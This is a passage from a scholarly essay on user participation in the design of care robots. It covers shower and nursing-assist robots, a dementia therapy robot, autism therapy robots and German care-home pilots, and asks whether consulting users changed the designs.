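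The skin check is the carers' most useful addition. Nurses have presumably always known about it, but it is not among the six concerns Sharkey and Sharkey listed in 2012, and an engineer could easily miss it. It also makes privacy harder to protect, because some users were glad to no longer be observed. They would be observed again if the robot examined their skin, and a separate check by a carer would still require them to undress for someone.

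### From the groups to the engineers

The focus groups were held partly to give the engineers more detailed feedback, and several requests resemble features of the robot that Zlatintsi and colleagues describe.

| What participants wanted | What the robot had by 2020 |
|---|---|
| Showers as long as the user likes | Stored preference for duration |
| Individual programmes | Stored scrubbing patterns and body parts to avoid |
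| Alarms and fall detection | Smartwatch that detects falls or inactivity, with the data available to staff in an app |
| Emergency stop | Spoken and gestural commands to stop |
| User in control of the robot | A choice of automatic, shared or manual control in one trial |

The resemblance does not prove that the groups caused any of this. Zlatintsi and colleagues describe the stored preferences and the smartwatch without mentioning the groups, and engineers would probably have included a stop command in a robot that scrubs people anyway. The changes that the researchers do trace to users came from hospital trials in Rome and Heidelberg. After the first round, the team made some gestures easier. Later, every participant in Heidelberg preferred a waterproof keyboard to a motion tracker worn on the hand, so the team used the keyboard.

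The trials also complicate what the groups said about control. Participants in swimwear sat under running water while the robot arm rinsed their upper back. The water reached the whole target area in automatic mode, but an average of 79% when users steered with some assistance and 64% when they steered without it. Zlatintsi and colleagues conclude that older people prefer full automation, but these figures measure coverage, and someone may prefer to steer the water even if they miss a bit.

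*Multimodal Signal Processing and Learning Aspects of Human-Robot Interaction* (2017) reports that the engineers tested depth images alongside colour video because of privacy concerns. They still used high-definition colour in the trials because they considered it essential for reading gestures. In the second round in Rome, the robot recognised about 83% of commands from speech alone and 83.5% from speech and gestures together. In Heidelberg, gestures helped more, raising the rate from 79.5% to 86%. A group working through the grid could reasonably have asked whether these gains justified a high-definition camera in the shower, although gestures matter more to someone who cannot speak clearly.

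The trials covered only the back and lower legs. The original objective also included the groin and buttocks, where people would probably most value washing without a carer. One carer Bhowmick and colleagues interviewed thought a robotic showerhead might let people wash their private parts themselves, which would be a simpler way to get much of the same benefit.

### Ethical risks on the engineers' own list

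PfleKoRo, a German project, is developing a robot to help nurses turn and hold bedridden patients. Nielsen, Langensiepen and colleagues describe in *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system* (2022) how the team collected ethical risks at the start, using a British guide to the ethical design of robots. Sixteen nurses took part in three online focus groups. Four intensive care patients and four relatives answered one open question about possible negative consequences.

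The team combined the prospective users' concerns with risks from the literature, its own members and a legal expert. A healthcare researcher and an engineer then added the ethical risks to the project's central risk analysis and the measures against them to its central list of requirements. Each requirement also has a method for checking it. For example, one risk is that the robot works less well for some patients. The robot must therefore cope equally well with different skin colours, accents, and male and female voices, which the team checks by testing the hardware and software.

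That risk came from the literature, and no participant had mentioned it. The team identified the risk of environmental damage. The nurses worried about broken bones, extra work, and losing the companionship of moving a patient with a colleague. The moderators did not ask about safety, but nurses raised it at the start and mentioned it most often when they named their priorities.

Some requirements are in tension. Nurses suggested giving the robot a name and making it look less industrial so that it would not frighten patients. The team also took a requirement from the literature to limit human-like design so that the robot would not deceive patients. A friendlier casing might satisfy both requirements, but it is harder to judge whether a name would.

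Six of the eight patients and relatives talked about staffing, and some feared that the robot would replace nurses. The nurses mentioned staffing only once among their priorities. This could be a real difference in concern, although the nurses also had many other subjects to discuss in their two hours.

### A therapy robot with hidden operators

Participants had more power in Care4All-Initial, a project that used a mobile robot in group therapy for people with dementia. *What helps, what hinders?* (Wasic, Erzgräber and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project's focus group met four times between 2017 and 2019. Each meeting had ten to twelve participants, including a care home resident with dementia, a therapist, a nurse, engineers and an ethicist. In the later meetings, they watched clips of the robot at work and held up coloured cards to show whether they wanted each function kept, changed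 or removed.

The researchers afterwards sorted the ethical concerns under the four principles of biomedical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. They placed deception under avoiding harm. In the robot's first sessions, engineers had steered it from outside the therapy room, so it seemed to act by itself. The focus group considered this deceptive but recognised that it was useful for the project.

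From the second set of sessions, therapists steered the robot with a tablet in the room. This was more honest, but the tablet took so much of their attention that they could not concentrate properly on the people with dementia. The group then asked for simpler, partly automatic controls. Automation would free the therapists. It would also address the deception in a different way, by making the robot's apparent independence more real.

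After reading out a news story, the robot used to add a comment such as "That sounds sad". Participants did not want it to show emotions, so the engineers replaced the comment with "What do you think of that?" Yet the group also criticised the robot's voice for lacking emotion.

Of the 32 functions the group suggested, the engineers built 13. Ethical concerns ruled out three: helping people eat, handling aggression and measuring emotions. One participant questioned whether a robot should read horoscopes to people with dementia, but the horoscopes stayed after the resident and the therapist explained that they were for fun.

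### Does a grid decide what people can find?

Klein and Schlömer discuss an objection to methods like theirs, taken from a review of the ethics literature. If researchers treat a robot as a neutral tool and assess it against a list of principles, they may never ask what good care is or how robots might change it. The six prompts of the Cambridge ethics canvas similarly left out the workplace.

The evidence from these projects only partly supports the objection. I-SUPPORT participants talked at length about relationships between people, and between people and robots, which Klein and Schlömer reported as additional issues. PfleKoRo's nurses raised safety unprompted. MEESTAR also includes the question of whether any aspect of a system is troubling enough that nobody should install it, so a group using the grid can reject a system.

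The ratings are a bigger problem. The fourth I-SUPPORT group put the shower at stage II in all seven dimensions, which would be convenient for any project with money to build a robot but doesn't show an engineer where to start. The reasons participants gave were much more informative than the stages they chose. The facilitators also noticed that the definitions of the dimensions blurred as the discussions went on, and some participants found three hours tiring.

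The best reply to the objection is that engineers cannot do much with an open-ended reflection on good care. In *AWOSE*, Strenge and Schack (2019) propose a process in which developers identify ethical issues with a predefined model and must then consider them systematically as they work. PfleKoRo's list does something similar, and it makes a concern harder to forget because someone eventually has to check the requirement. Bhowmick and colleagues, who cite the I-SUPPORT focus groups, also want to turn broad ethical considerations into specific decisions about sensing, data and control.

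This works for a camera or a stop button, but less well for staffing, because no change to a robot can prevent a hospital from counting it as a nurse. MEESTAR's organisational and social levels are meant for such problems, but I-SUPPORT's fourth group concentrated on the individual level, and Klein and Schlömer left the other two for later groups with a more advanced prototype. By then, the people who decide on staffing would be discussing a robot that was already largely built.

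A team could avoid some of the steering by asking open questions first, as PfleKoRo did with its patients, and sorting the answers afterwards, as the dementia project did. It would show participants the grid last, to see whether they had missed anything. The team would also need to name someone able to act on each concern, which for staffing means a manager or an insurer.

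## Autistic people's objections to robots built for autism therapy

Some of the autistic people whom therapy robots are meant to help reject the goal of the therapy. They doubt that anyone should be teaching eye contact, so a safer or more private robot for teaching it would not resolve their objection. The people who discussed the shower robot disagreed about cameras and carers, but they took it for granted that washing was worthwhile.

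### What the therapy involves

In robot-assisted autism therapy, an autistic person, usually a child, practises social behaviour with a robot. The robot may wave and wait for the child to copy it, take turns in a game, or look at a picture until the child looks too. *Robot-Assisted Autism Therapy (RAAT)*, a review of research from 2005 to 2021, describes robots that encourage eye contact and suggest answers while the child talks to another child.

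Developers like robots for their predictability. According to the association euRobotics, autistic children feel comfortable with machines whose behaviour and social signals are fairly simple. Unlike a therapist, a robot can repeat a smile exactly. But the therapy takes a lot of staff time, because an additional therapist, usually hidden from the child, steers the robot by remote control. DREAM, an EU-funded project that began in 2014, set out to build a robot that could do more by itself under a therapist's supervision.

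In *Robots for Autism Therapy*, Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati cover 304 studies from 2001 to 2024. They find that robots can prompt engagement and new social behaviour, but that evidence that the benefits last or carry over to other situations is still limited.

### The DREAM survey

In a survey published in 2016, DREAM's researchers asked 416 people about ethics. *Stakeholder acceptance of a robot-assisted social training scenario for autistic children* (Frenkel, Kirst and colleagues, 2025) reports that 85% of the respondents approved of using robots in autism therapy and diagnosis. Most were happy for a robot to assist a therapist but not to replace one. In the Eurobarometer poll, most people wanted care robots banned. The DREAM respondents were far more favourable, perhaps because the questions they answered gave the robot a limited job.

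Of the 416 respondents, 22% were parents of autistic children and 16% were therapists or teachers. The project's summary of the sample has no separate figure for autistic people. Autism organisations passed the questionnaire on to their members, so some respondents may well have been autistic, but their answers cannot be compared with the parents'.

The survey seems to have changed little. The researchers recommended keeping a therapist in charge, which was already the project's aim. They also suggested that animal-like robots might be less problematic than very human-looking ones. DREAM used NAO, a small humanoid that is clearly a robot.

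The project's ethicists later examined its assumptions more closely. *Robot Enhanced Therapy for Children with Autism (DREAM)* (Richardson, Coeckelbergh and colleagues, 2018) drew on this work to propose a social model of autism. A social model locates much of disability in barriers and other people's attitudes, while a medical model locates it in the person. Some parents told the ethicists that robots might be attractive mainly because they need less labour than speech and language therapy. Parents also described affectionate children who were close to people and animals, and members of a Leicestershire group for people with Asperger's syndrome wanted more social activities. These accounts cast doubt on the idea that autistic people would rather deal with machines. The article appeared in DREAM's final year.

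### What 142 papers show

*Are Robots Ready to Deliver Autism Inclusion?* (Rizvi and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence about the field. Naba Rizvi, the lead author, is an autistic computer scientist, and the review is also a chapter of her dissertation, *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025). Her team selected 142 papers published between 2016 and 2022 that named autistic people as a robot's users. They considered at most the 50 most relevant results from each journal or conference, so the sample is large but not complete. Three of the researchers read the papers several times and coded what each robot was for, who took part and at what stage.

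Nearly 90% of the papers included no input from autistic people in the design. In 17.7%, or about 25 papers, the researchers consulted only therapists, carers or special educators, and autistic people had no say at any stage. Most teams therefore involved autistic people only later, presumably to try out a robot that already existed. Most of the studies (86%) also included no adults.

UC San Diego's *Computer Science Researchers Are Getting it Wrong* turns the review's main figure into a claim that nearly 90% of researchers "didn't bother to ask autistic people if they need the technologies". The review did not measure whether researchers asked this. The true share could be even higher, since a team can ask children about a robot's design without asking whether they want the therapy. In *Do different robot appearances change emotion recognition in children with ASD?*, for example, autistic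 children helped to choose the look of a robot called CASTOR, and preferred fantastic characters with childlike, exaggerated features. Parents and therapists identified what the robot should work on, such as verbal communication and expressing feelings.

Rizvi and colleagues classed 129 of the 142 papers as applying the medical model, and 122 papers focused on treatment or diagnosis. The published figure for the medical model is 93.5% rather than 91%, probably because it leaves out four papers that fitted neither model. These numbers depend heavily on a coding rule. Each paper was classified by the robot's proposed use, and therapy, diagnosis and skills training always counted as medical because, the researchers reasoned, such robots make autistic people adapt to other people's norms. This rule puts a robot that drills a child in eye contact in the same category as one that helps an adult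 rehearse for an interview the adult wants to pass. Rizvi and colleagues acknowledge that autistic adults have expressed interest in developing social skills.

### The case against the therapy

Critics worry mainly about masking, which means suppressing autistic behaviour or imitating other people's behaviour to pass as non-autistic. *Co-Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (Zohar, Benhamou and Laban, 2026) cites research on the cognitive, emotional and social harms of masking. A child whom a robot praises for eye contact may be learning to communicate or learning to tolerate discomfort to please adults. A study that only counts glances would record success in either case.

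Critics also think the therapy should train non-autistic people instead of, or at least as well as, autistic people. They draw on Damian Milton's "double empathy problem", the theory that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. If so, it is unfair to train only one side. Rizvi and colleagues found little work on robots that teach non-autistic people how to interact with autistic people. Rizvi has tested a communication course for non-autistic people, and her findings suggest that such training may encourage fairer communication, though it is not obvious that a course like this needs a robot.

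Rizvi argues that robots designed to control autistic people's "aggression" distract from the harm of living in "a society that just can't seem to accept that we exist", as UC San Diego quotes her. *Love, Joy, and Autism Robots* (2024) found that the dominant direction in autism robotics corresponds to the research priority that autistic people ranked 24th out of 25. Spiel, Frauenberger and colleagues concluded that technology for autistic children more generally mostly treats autism as a deficit to correct and the children as a secondary audience.

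In most of the 76 studies with humanlike robots, the robot acted as a mentor. Rizvi and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that this role presents autistic people as deficient in humanity. The charge has a historical basis, since earlier psychologists did question whether autistic children had a basic human trait. But a robot that explains the rules of a game is also a mentor, and a child may see it as just a talking toy.

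### What parents and clinicians reply

Almost all the parents interviewed for *Effects of Parental Involvement in Robot-Assisted Autism Therapy* called the therapy a worthwhile addition to traditional therapies. One said their child adored the robot and looked for it every day. Another child had been afraid at the first meeting "and still is".

Clinicians argue that the difficulties are real whatever people call them. Frenkel and colleagues point out that trouble reading emotional signals can make friendships hard to keep, and that trouble managing emotions can add to anxiety, depression or aggression. They therefore consider early help crucial. A parent of a seven-year-old might add that their child can't wait the decades society may take to become more accepting.

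This reply works better for some goals than for others. Being able to tell someone that you are in pain helps you even among people who accept you completely, whereas eye contact mostly reassures the other person. Judging each goal separately could settle much of the dispute, and CASTOR's aim of helping children to express feelings would probably be easier to defend than counting their glances. The reply also depends on the therapy working, and the parents' satisfaction cannot show that a child keeps the skills after the robot has gone.

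### Autistic adults in two recent studies

Frenkel and colleagues surveyed 40 autistic adults, 40 professionals and 43 caregivers in Germany. Respondents watched a video of a Pepper robot training children aged 7 to 12 to recognise emotions in faces. The robot also led the children through breathing exercises during a video game designed to frustrate them. A second video showed the same training on a tablet with an on-screen character.

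Of the 123 respondents, 72 rated their acceptance of the robot above 60 out of 100. All three groups preferred the tablet on average, and their acceptance ratings did not differ significantly. Autistic adults would probably have given lower ratings if they broadly rejected such training, though they did voice more concerns.

| People with each concern (robot / tablet) | 40 autistic adults | 40 professionals | 43 caregivers |
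|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 11 / 8 | 8 / 3 | 7 / 5 |
| Effort | 11 / 2 | 12 / 0 | 16 / 3 |
| Ethical concerns | 8 / 6 | 6 / 2 | 4 / 2 |
| Other | 10 / 11 | 5 / 8 | 7 / 7 |

Replacing the robot with a tablet removed most of the professionals' ethical concerns but only a quarter of the autistic adults' concerns. Some of the autistic adults may have objected to the training rather than the robot, which would explain the difference. But the numbers are tiny, and the published categories do not show what the concerns were.

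Zohar and colleagues asked five autistic men, aged 18 to 52, what a robot for adults should do. The men talked and added notes to a shared whiteboard during a 90-minute online session. One of the researchers is autistic and helped plan the study and interpret the results.

The men's early associations with social robots included "replacement". One compared a helpful robot to a child's bicycle with stabilisers that never come off, and another said, "The robot should teach us to live without it." They also wanted it to argue with them, because AI systems that always agree are poor preparation for dealing with people who disagree. They would practise with it in private and choose its age, gender and manner. It would point out their mistakes more bluntly than they would point out a friend's.

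The participants did not want the robot with them on a date, even when the facilitator told them to assume that it was secure and recorded nothing. One man said he would exclude it from "any situation where you wouldn't take your mother". Another worried about how it would look to have a little robot whispering in his ear, like Jiminy Cricket coaching Pinocchio. A visible robot might also make people suspect others of using one when they weren't.

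The fear of replacement is similar to the loss of human contact on the experts' list. The concern that people without a robot will be viewed with suspicion is harder to find there, and it gives designers a clear reason to keep the robot at home. So far the session has produced design requirements but no robot.

In the published quotations, no participant objects to training on the grounds that it amounts to masking. The researchers take that argument from the literature. One participant wanted enough practice to become "a kind of adapter to every situation". He chose this goal himself and could drop it, which is much harder for a seven-year-old, though a critic might still call it masking. Under Rizvi and colleagues' coding rule, his robot would count as skills training and therefore as medical.

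### Consulting people after the purpose is fixed

Asking whether a robot may assist in autism therapy takes the therapy's aims for granted. Frenkel and colleagues let respondents reject both the robot and the tablet, and about 7% did, but both versions taught the same lessons. An autistic researcher helped set Zohar and colleagues' agenda, but they still invited people to discuss a robot for social-cognition training. A participant who thought the money should be spent on training employers instead could have said so at the end, but that was outside the topic they had been asked to discuss.

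High approval in this kind of consultation may mean that people support the goal, or only that they prefer this way of pursuing it to the alternative they were offered. To find out which, researchers would have to consult autistic people before applying for money to build a robot, and include options such as quieter classrooms or lessons for classmates.

This is awkward for a robotics laboratory, which usually gets funding by promising a robot. Rizvi's dissertation also includes interviews with 16 people who design, build or research humanlike AI. Some did not think neurodiversity was their responsibility, and limited funding and organisational priorities often constrained those who did. A funder could help by paying for the consultation separately and accepting "no robot" as an outcome.

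### Who may speak for a child

Parents usually have the legal authority to decide about a child's therapy, and they may be the only people who can tell tiredness from fear in a child who does not talk. But the results of therapy also affect parents, and a goal that makes family life easier is not always the one that matters most to the child. UC San Diego lists a question from Rizvi and colleagues about whether non-autistic third parties had more influence on the design than autistic users. By this test, the parents involved in CASTOR had too much say over its purpose, even if they knew their children well.

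Autistic adults can describe what it is like to receive therapy, and Frenkel and colleagues recommend consulting them when children cannot answer for themselves. But half of the autistic adults in the Frenkel survey had a university education, and all could complete a 30-minute online questionnaire. A parent whose child needs constant support may reasonably doubt that these adults speak for that child. Autistic adults also disagree with one another. Rizvi wants researchers to reconsider treatment as a goal, while the men in Zohar and colleagues' session designed a robot to train them.

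Many autistic children can say for themselves what they think of these robots. The robot in the German survey was for children without intellectual disabilities, at least some of whom could have given their views on it. In *Gender and diagnostic differences in children's preferences for social robot design*, researchers asked autistic children directly, and the children believed such robots could be useful. They emphasised play and social uses, while the adult experts raised concerns about emotional dependency. The children's answers are good evidence about what children enjoy, but a child can hardly be expected to foresee the harm of years of masking.

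People who do not use speech can often take part if researchers accommodate them. One of the five men in Zohar and colleagues' session had higher support needs and typed his contributions with a parent's help. The parent and the facilitator read them aloud, and the researchers gave them the same weight as spoken remarks. Offering an independent helper would also be worthwhile, since few people would criticise their parents' choices in a message a parent will read aloud.

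Researchers have to rely on behaviour to judge whether a child who neither speaks nor types objects to the robot. If the child keeps backing away from it, the therapist can stop, whatever the parents think of the programme. This lets the child end the sessions but gives them no say in the purpose of the therapy, and it does not help a child who enjoys the robot at six but resents the training at twenty-five. Adults who had the therapy as children would be the best people to ask about such resentment. Research on these robots began in 2001, so some of the first participants are now adults, and a follow-up study could ask them whether they would choose the therapy for a child like themselves.

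## Care-robot projects in which participation changed little

Many autistic people objected to therapy robots whose developers had never consulted them. The developers of the care robots in this section did consult older people, and sociologists studied what followed. Many of the older people said the robot was for somebody else or that they did not want it, but the projects mostly carried on as planned.

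### A health robot for somebody lonelier

Neven (2010), in *'But obviously not for me'*, studied designers and older people as they tested a prototype robot together. The designers wanted the robot to improve older people's health and imagined a user who needed it and would be glad to have it. The older people imagined the user as a lonely old person who needed care and company, but presented themselves as healthy, independent and mentally fit people who were helping with research.

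Neven thinks the testers were resisting a stereotype. Wanting the robot would have meant admitting to being old and needy, but as helpers, they could enjoy playing with it without changing how they saw themselves. A simpler explanation is that the testers were right that they didn't need a health robot, since a fit 75-year-old with plenty of friends may have no use for one.

Whichever explanation is correct, the testers' views did not change the designers' general picture of older users or influence their design practices, according to Neven. This could happen if a team measuring enjoyment recorded a remark like "I enjoyed it, but it's for someone lonelier" as a success. Neven warns that designers who ignore such remarks may end up with a product older people refuse to use.

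If testers in a consultation are thinking of a lonely stranger, their opinions on ethical issues such as deception or privacy are guesses about that stranger. The Plymouth roboticists guessed in the same way when they chose a seal for older people.

Designers' ideas about users may be hard to change because meeting users is only one source of them. In *Of robots and humans* (2020), an ethnographic study of two robot laboratories, Fischer, Östlund and Peine show that engineers form their picture of the user during design work. A researcher's blog post at KTH, the Swedish university where Östlund works, concludes that user involvement has to fit into engineers' daily work. A report on testers' self-image probably doesn't fit into that work unless someone turns it into a decision about the robot.

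### "Too young" at 69 or over

Pino, Boulay and colleagues (2015), in *Are we ready for robots that care for us?*, found a similar reaction in Paris. They held seven focus groups with 25 people in total: ten with mild cognitive impairment (problems with memory or thinking that are milder than dementia), seven informal carers of people with dementia, and eight healthy older adults. A moderator demonstrated RobuLAB 10, a wheeled robot with a touchscreen, and showed pictures and videos of other robots. Participants then rated how useful such a robot would be and whether they would use one.

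| Average rating from 0 to 3 | Mild cognitive impairment | Informal carers | Healthy older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 1.9 | 1.86 | 1.13 |
| Would use it now | 1.1 | 1.29 | 0.13 |
| Would use it in future | 2.2 | 1.67 | 2.13 |

One healthy participant said the robot was not useful "because I am too young", although the healthy group was aged 69 to 86 and was on average about six years older than the people with cognitive impairment. Others thought the robot would suit disabled people, or wished that a mother with dementia could have had one. One preferred not to think about the future, out of fear of what was coming.

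Pino and colleagues compare this with Neven's findings and suggest that healthy participants were distancing themselves from a group they viewed negatively. All eight did volunteer work, compared with eight of the other 17 participants, so helping others may have been a natural way for them to see the session. (The researchers had recruited them through associations for older people, which probably explains some of the volunteering.)

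The ratings fit the simpler explanation at least as well. People with memory problems, and those caring for someone with dementia, saw more use for the robot than healthy participants did. The healthy participants were also quite willing to use one later, which would be surprising if they found the idea demeaning. But the groups were tiny, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

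The presentation may also have encouraged the "not for me" reaction. The researchers say they avoided restricting the robot to dementia care so that healthy people could picture themselves using it. Yet all seven examples featured Mr A, who was 81, lived alone and had trouble with his memory, so a healthy woman of 70 could reasonably conclude that the robot was for someone like him.

Only the participants with cognitive impairment worried that having a robot would mark them out. One said people might think they were "not worth a human company". The 2012 list of six concerns includes the loss of human contact, but not what others might infer from that loss, which was this participant's worry. However, researchers, including Neven, had already written about stigmatising robots. Pino and colleagues recommend letting people customise their robots, which might make them look less childish but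 would not hide that someone has been given a machine.

Earlier research supports the pattern. Pino and colleagues cite 2013 work by Frennert and colleagues in which older people were reluctant to imagine having an assistive robot at home. More recent evidence is mixed. The older adults who met EMO and AIBI in Vancouver in 2025 talked readily about companionship and reminders, though one of the most enthusiastic stories was about someone's mother-in-law, not the person telling it. *Assistive robotics for healthy aging* (2026) says that developers still rely on "lazy assumptions about heterogeneous user groups". This suggests that Neven's criticism of designers remains relevant, but it does not show that older people still think the robots are for somebody else.

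To test whether the stereotype of a frail and lonely user puts people off the robot, researchers could describe the same robot to two similar groups, telling the first that its user is frail and lonely and the second that its user is busy. If the second group were much more willing to have it, the stereotype would explain some of the reluctance. Equal reluctance would suggest that people had no use for the robot.

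### Two robots in a German care home

WiMi-Care was a much more ambitious attempt at participation. It ran from November 2008 to October 2011 with funding from the German research ministry. Sociologists at the University of Duisburg-Essen brought together a care home, an interface design company and the developers of two robots. One was Care-O-bot 3, which ACCOMPANY later used in its research. The other, CASERO, was a driverless transport vehicle adapted from industrial models.

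The project used scenario-based design, in which designers draw the planned use of a product as a story, much like a comic strip. In *The Operation of Autonomous Mobile Robot Assistants*, Compagna, Derpmann and Mauz (2009) report that researchers began by observing every shift, holding focus groups and interviews, and reading the home's manuals. The researchers summarised their findings in three invented characters: two residents and a 43-year-old nurse who wanted more time with residents but was kept busy by logistics and paperwork.

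The designers then drew scenarios, the developers checked whether they were technically possible, and staff and residents commented on the revised drawings. These rounds were supposed to continue until nobody wanted further changes, and only then would the engineers start building. After a week-long pilot in May 2010, the team revised its plans and later held a second pilot.

*Vorstellung von 4 Servicerobotik-Szenarien für den Einsatz in einer Pflegeeinrichtung* (Compagna, Derpmann and colleagues, 2009) presents the four scenarios that emerged. CASERO would carry laundry, meals and medicines. At night it would patrol the corridors with a first-aid kit and alert staff if it found someone on the floor. Care-O-bot would serve drinks, record how much each resident drank, and offer games, music and poems.

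Compagna (2011), in *Robot-User Interaction within User-orientated Developments*, lists seven steps and who was in charge of each. Users were in charge of two, the analysis of needs and the pilot, while designers were in charge of three and developers two. The list slightly understates the users' part, since a poster from WiMi-Care shows that the team also presented scenarios to them twice before the first pilot.

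| Stage | What users could influence | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of needs | Which problems the team heard about | Staff wanted help with transport, and residents wanted little or nothing |
| Drawings | Details of the planned use | Care-O-bot stayed out of bedrooms |
| Technical check and building | Nothing directly | CASERO got a laundry container that was too tall |
| Pilots | Reactions to a working robot | Care-O-bot began greeting people as it entered |

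The most important ethical change was keeping Care-O-bot out of bedrooms. Staff objected that it would violate residents' privacy there, and in the final scenario it served drinks only in shared areas. But the developers also doubted that the robot could do the job in bedrooms. A carer will go into a bedroom and insist that someone drinks, and the developers thought the project could not produce a robot that persuaded people without annoying them. It is therefore unclear whether the staff's objection would have kept the robot out of bedrooms if the engineers had been able to make it work there.

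The drinks scenario shows how much was settled beforehand. Compagna and colleagues say the idea of serving drinks came from what Care-O-bot could already do. It could operate a water dispenser, handle cups and find its way to the common room. Dehydration is a serious problem in care homes, and busy staff often filled in the drinking records from memory. If the team had started with dehydration rather than a robot, it might have considered adding staff at mealtimes or using a cup that measures how much someone has drunk.

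### What the residents said

Residents were much less interested than staff. *Zwischenergebnisse der Bedarfsanalyse für den Einsatz von Servicerobotik in einer Pflegeeinrichtung* (Compagna, Derpmann and colleagues, 2009), an interim report on the needs analysis, divides them into two groups. Apart from a few technology enthusiasts, those who relied on intensive care rejected the robots and reported no need for them. Those who did not yet need such care were ambivalent. They liked the thought of keeping their privacy and not being a burden, as did some of the people consulted about the shower robot, but they doubted that the technology was ready.

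The researchers attributed many of the fears to unease and a lack of knowledge. One resident asked what would happen if the robot went berserk. Another pointed out that a robot without arms couldn't press the buttons in the lift. That is a valid point about a transport vehicle in a building with several floors, but the researchers cited it as an example of how hard it was for residents to assess the technology.

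Residents also feared losing human contact, a concern ethicists had been writing about for years. The researchers noticed from residents' comments that most of their contact with staff took place during physical care, so a robot that took over a care task would also remove that contact. The researchers suspected that residents would object less if carers also spent time with them for other reasons. The complaint was therefore partly about how the home already worked, which a better robot could not have fixed.

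The report nevertheless treats the residents' rejection as secondary, on the grounds that robots would be most welcome in logistics, where they would not need to interact with residents. That is a fair argument for a laundry vehicle, but it does not justify having a robot approach people with a glass of water or invite them to play chess, both of which the project went ahead with.

The researchers could cite the pilot in their defence. *Pilotanwendungen* (Compagna, Derpmann and colleagues, 2010) reports that many residents were willing to let Care-O-bot speak to them and to accept a drink from it. People may dislike a robot in a drawing and still accept it in the common room. However, taking a drink from a new robot during a one-week trial does not show that residents wanted it there every day. About half of the residents who had helped to develop the scenarios had also died before the pilot,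 so the project could not compare their earlier reactions with their reactions to the robot itself.

### A laundry container nobody had measured

The pilots led to practical changes. For example, Care-O-bot startled some residents because it moved so quietly that they did not notice it until it offered them a drink. Engineers programmed it on the spot to announce itself with phrases such as "It's me again".

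The laundry container was harder to fix. Compagna, Derpmann and colleagues (2011) explain in *Fazit* that bags of wet laundry could weigh 15 kg, and some carers had to lift them to chest height to reach the opening. The team had used an early sketch throughout the consultation, and carers had not paid much attention to the size of the container in it. The engineers realised that the real container had to be bigger, but they made it too big. A carer could have found the problem in a few minutes by trying to lift a bag of wet towels into a cardboard mock-up.

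Staff liked CASERO and could imagine it saving them work. They were less impressed with Care-O-bot, which they said would have to be much faster and more independent to be any help. Compagna and colleagues did not expect robots of that kind to be ready for the market in the foreseeable future. Care-O-bot's developers at the Fraunhofer institute were more positive and took its acceptance during the pilot as encouragement to continue.

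### Why the sociologists thought influence was limited

The project's own sociologists, Compagna, Derpmann and Shire (2010), acknowledge in *Szenarien als Grenzobjekte* that users' wishes passed through three filters before reaching the drawings. Researchers interpreted what people needed, developers ruled out what they considered impossible, and designers decided how to draw the rest. A wish could be lost at any of these points without anyone deliberately rejecting it.

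They also observe that the scenarios came from outside the care home. The solution offered to carers matched only some of their problems, and residents largely rejected it. The drawings were meant to give everyone a common object to discuss, but the same picture might suggest less lifting to a nurse and a chance to test new navigation software to an engineer.

By the end of the project, the sociologists were also asking whether users should always be involved. Carers found it hard to think beyond the documentation software they already used, and Compagna and colleagues worried that this could prevent a more efficient design. They may have been right about the interface, but the carers knew the routine and would have to run two systems if the new one didn't fit it, so their reluctance deserved more investigation than a drawing allows.

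Compagna and Kohlbacher (2015), in *The limits of participatory technology development*, later drew a different lesson from the WiMi-Care project and stressed that participation should be viewed strictly from the bottom up. The project could hardly have taken that view, because its plan included both robots from the start. With the staff's help, residents could keep a robot out of their bedrooms, but they had no obvious way to prevent its use in the rest of the building.

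Participation therefore did little to change the project's direction, but it improved some details. For example, a robot that greets people before offering them a drink is less likely to startle them. As with the shower robot, users had the most effect where an engineer could turn their reaction into a requirement.

### Is this participation-washing?

Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). The term, modelled on "greenwashing", describes how an organisation gains legitimacy by consulting people while keeping control of the decisions that matter. Sloane and colleagues distinguish consultation from participation as work, in which people supply useful labour, often with little credit, and from participation as justice, which requires lasting relationships and attention to who holds power.

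The charge applies fairly well to Neven's testers. They gave the designers their time and their reactions to the prototype, but how they saw themselves did not change the design. A company could still truthfully say that it had tested the robot with older people. Neven's account doesn't imply that the designers were cynical, and the charge doesn't depend on it, because a well-meant consultation can lend the same legitimacy.

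WiMi-Care is harder to judge. CASERO's developers valued participation partly because it could increase acceptance and so reduce the risks of development, a motive critics would expect a manufacturer to have. But the project also published the residents' rejection, the staff's complaints and its own doubts about the method. Anyone using participation only to make a decision look legitimate would have left most of this out.

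Before a project starts, a funder could check for participation-washing by asking what the team will do if participants say no. If the team would revise the scenario, participants are helping to refine a product, and the project should describe their role that way. More sessions would not change this. *Assistive robotics for healthy aging* attributes the small number of assistive robots in everyday use partly to inadequate or missing co-design, but WiMi-Care had three years of consultation and still did not produce a drinks robot that staff found useful.

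### Teaching in both directions

In *Steps Toward Participatory Design of Social Robots* (2017), Lee, Šabanović and colleagues tried to give older people a larger role in designing robots. They based the project on mutual learning, in which the researchers taught older adults with depression what robots could do, and the participants taught the researchers what it was like to live with depression. The approach comes from Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, where researchers worked with trade unions so that employees could help shape new computer systems.

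Mutual learning differs most clearly from WiMi-Care in how it deals with ignorance. When residents asked how a robot would get through a door, the German researchers treated their lack of knowledge as a challenge for introducing the robots. Under mutual learning, researchers would show residents how the robot works and then ask them again. The researchers could also learn from the residents, for example that someone might look forward to being washed because it is their longest conversation of the day.

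Mutual learning can also avoid the "not for me" problem. People with depression who teach researchers about their own lives do not have to imagine a lonely stranger, and their role is more dignified than that of the needy user. However, people have to accept the label of depression to join the project, so those who most dislike such labels will probably stay away.

The project mainly changed the participants' role and the ideas for robots that came out of the work. It produced design concepts but did not put a finished robot into people's homes, so it cannot show that mutual learning leads to a better robot. The researchers also still chose the subject, and a robotics team that learns a great deal about depression will tend to look for a robotic solution. Older people who dislike the result of a research project can usually only leave, whereas the Scandinavian employees had unions to bargain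 for them.

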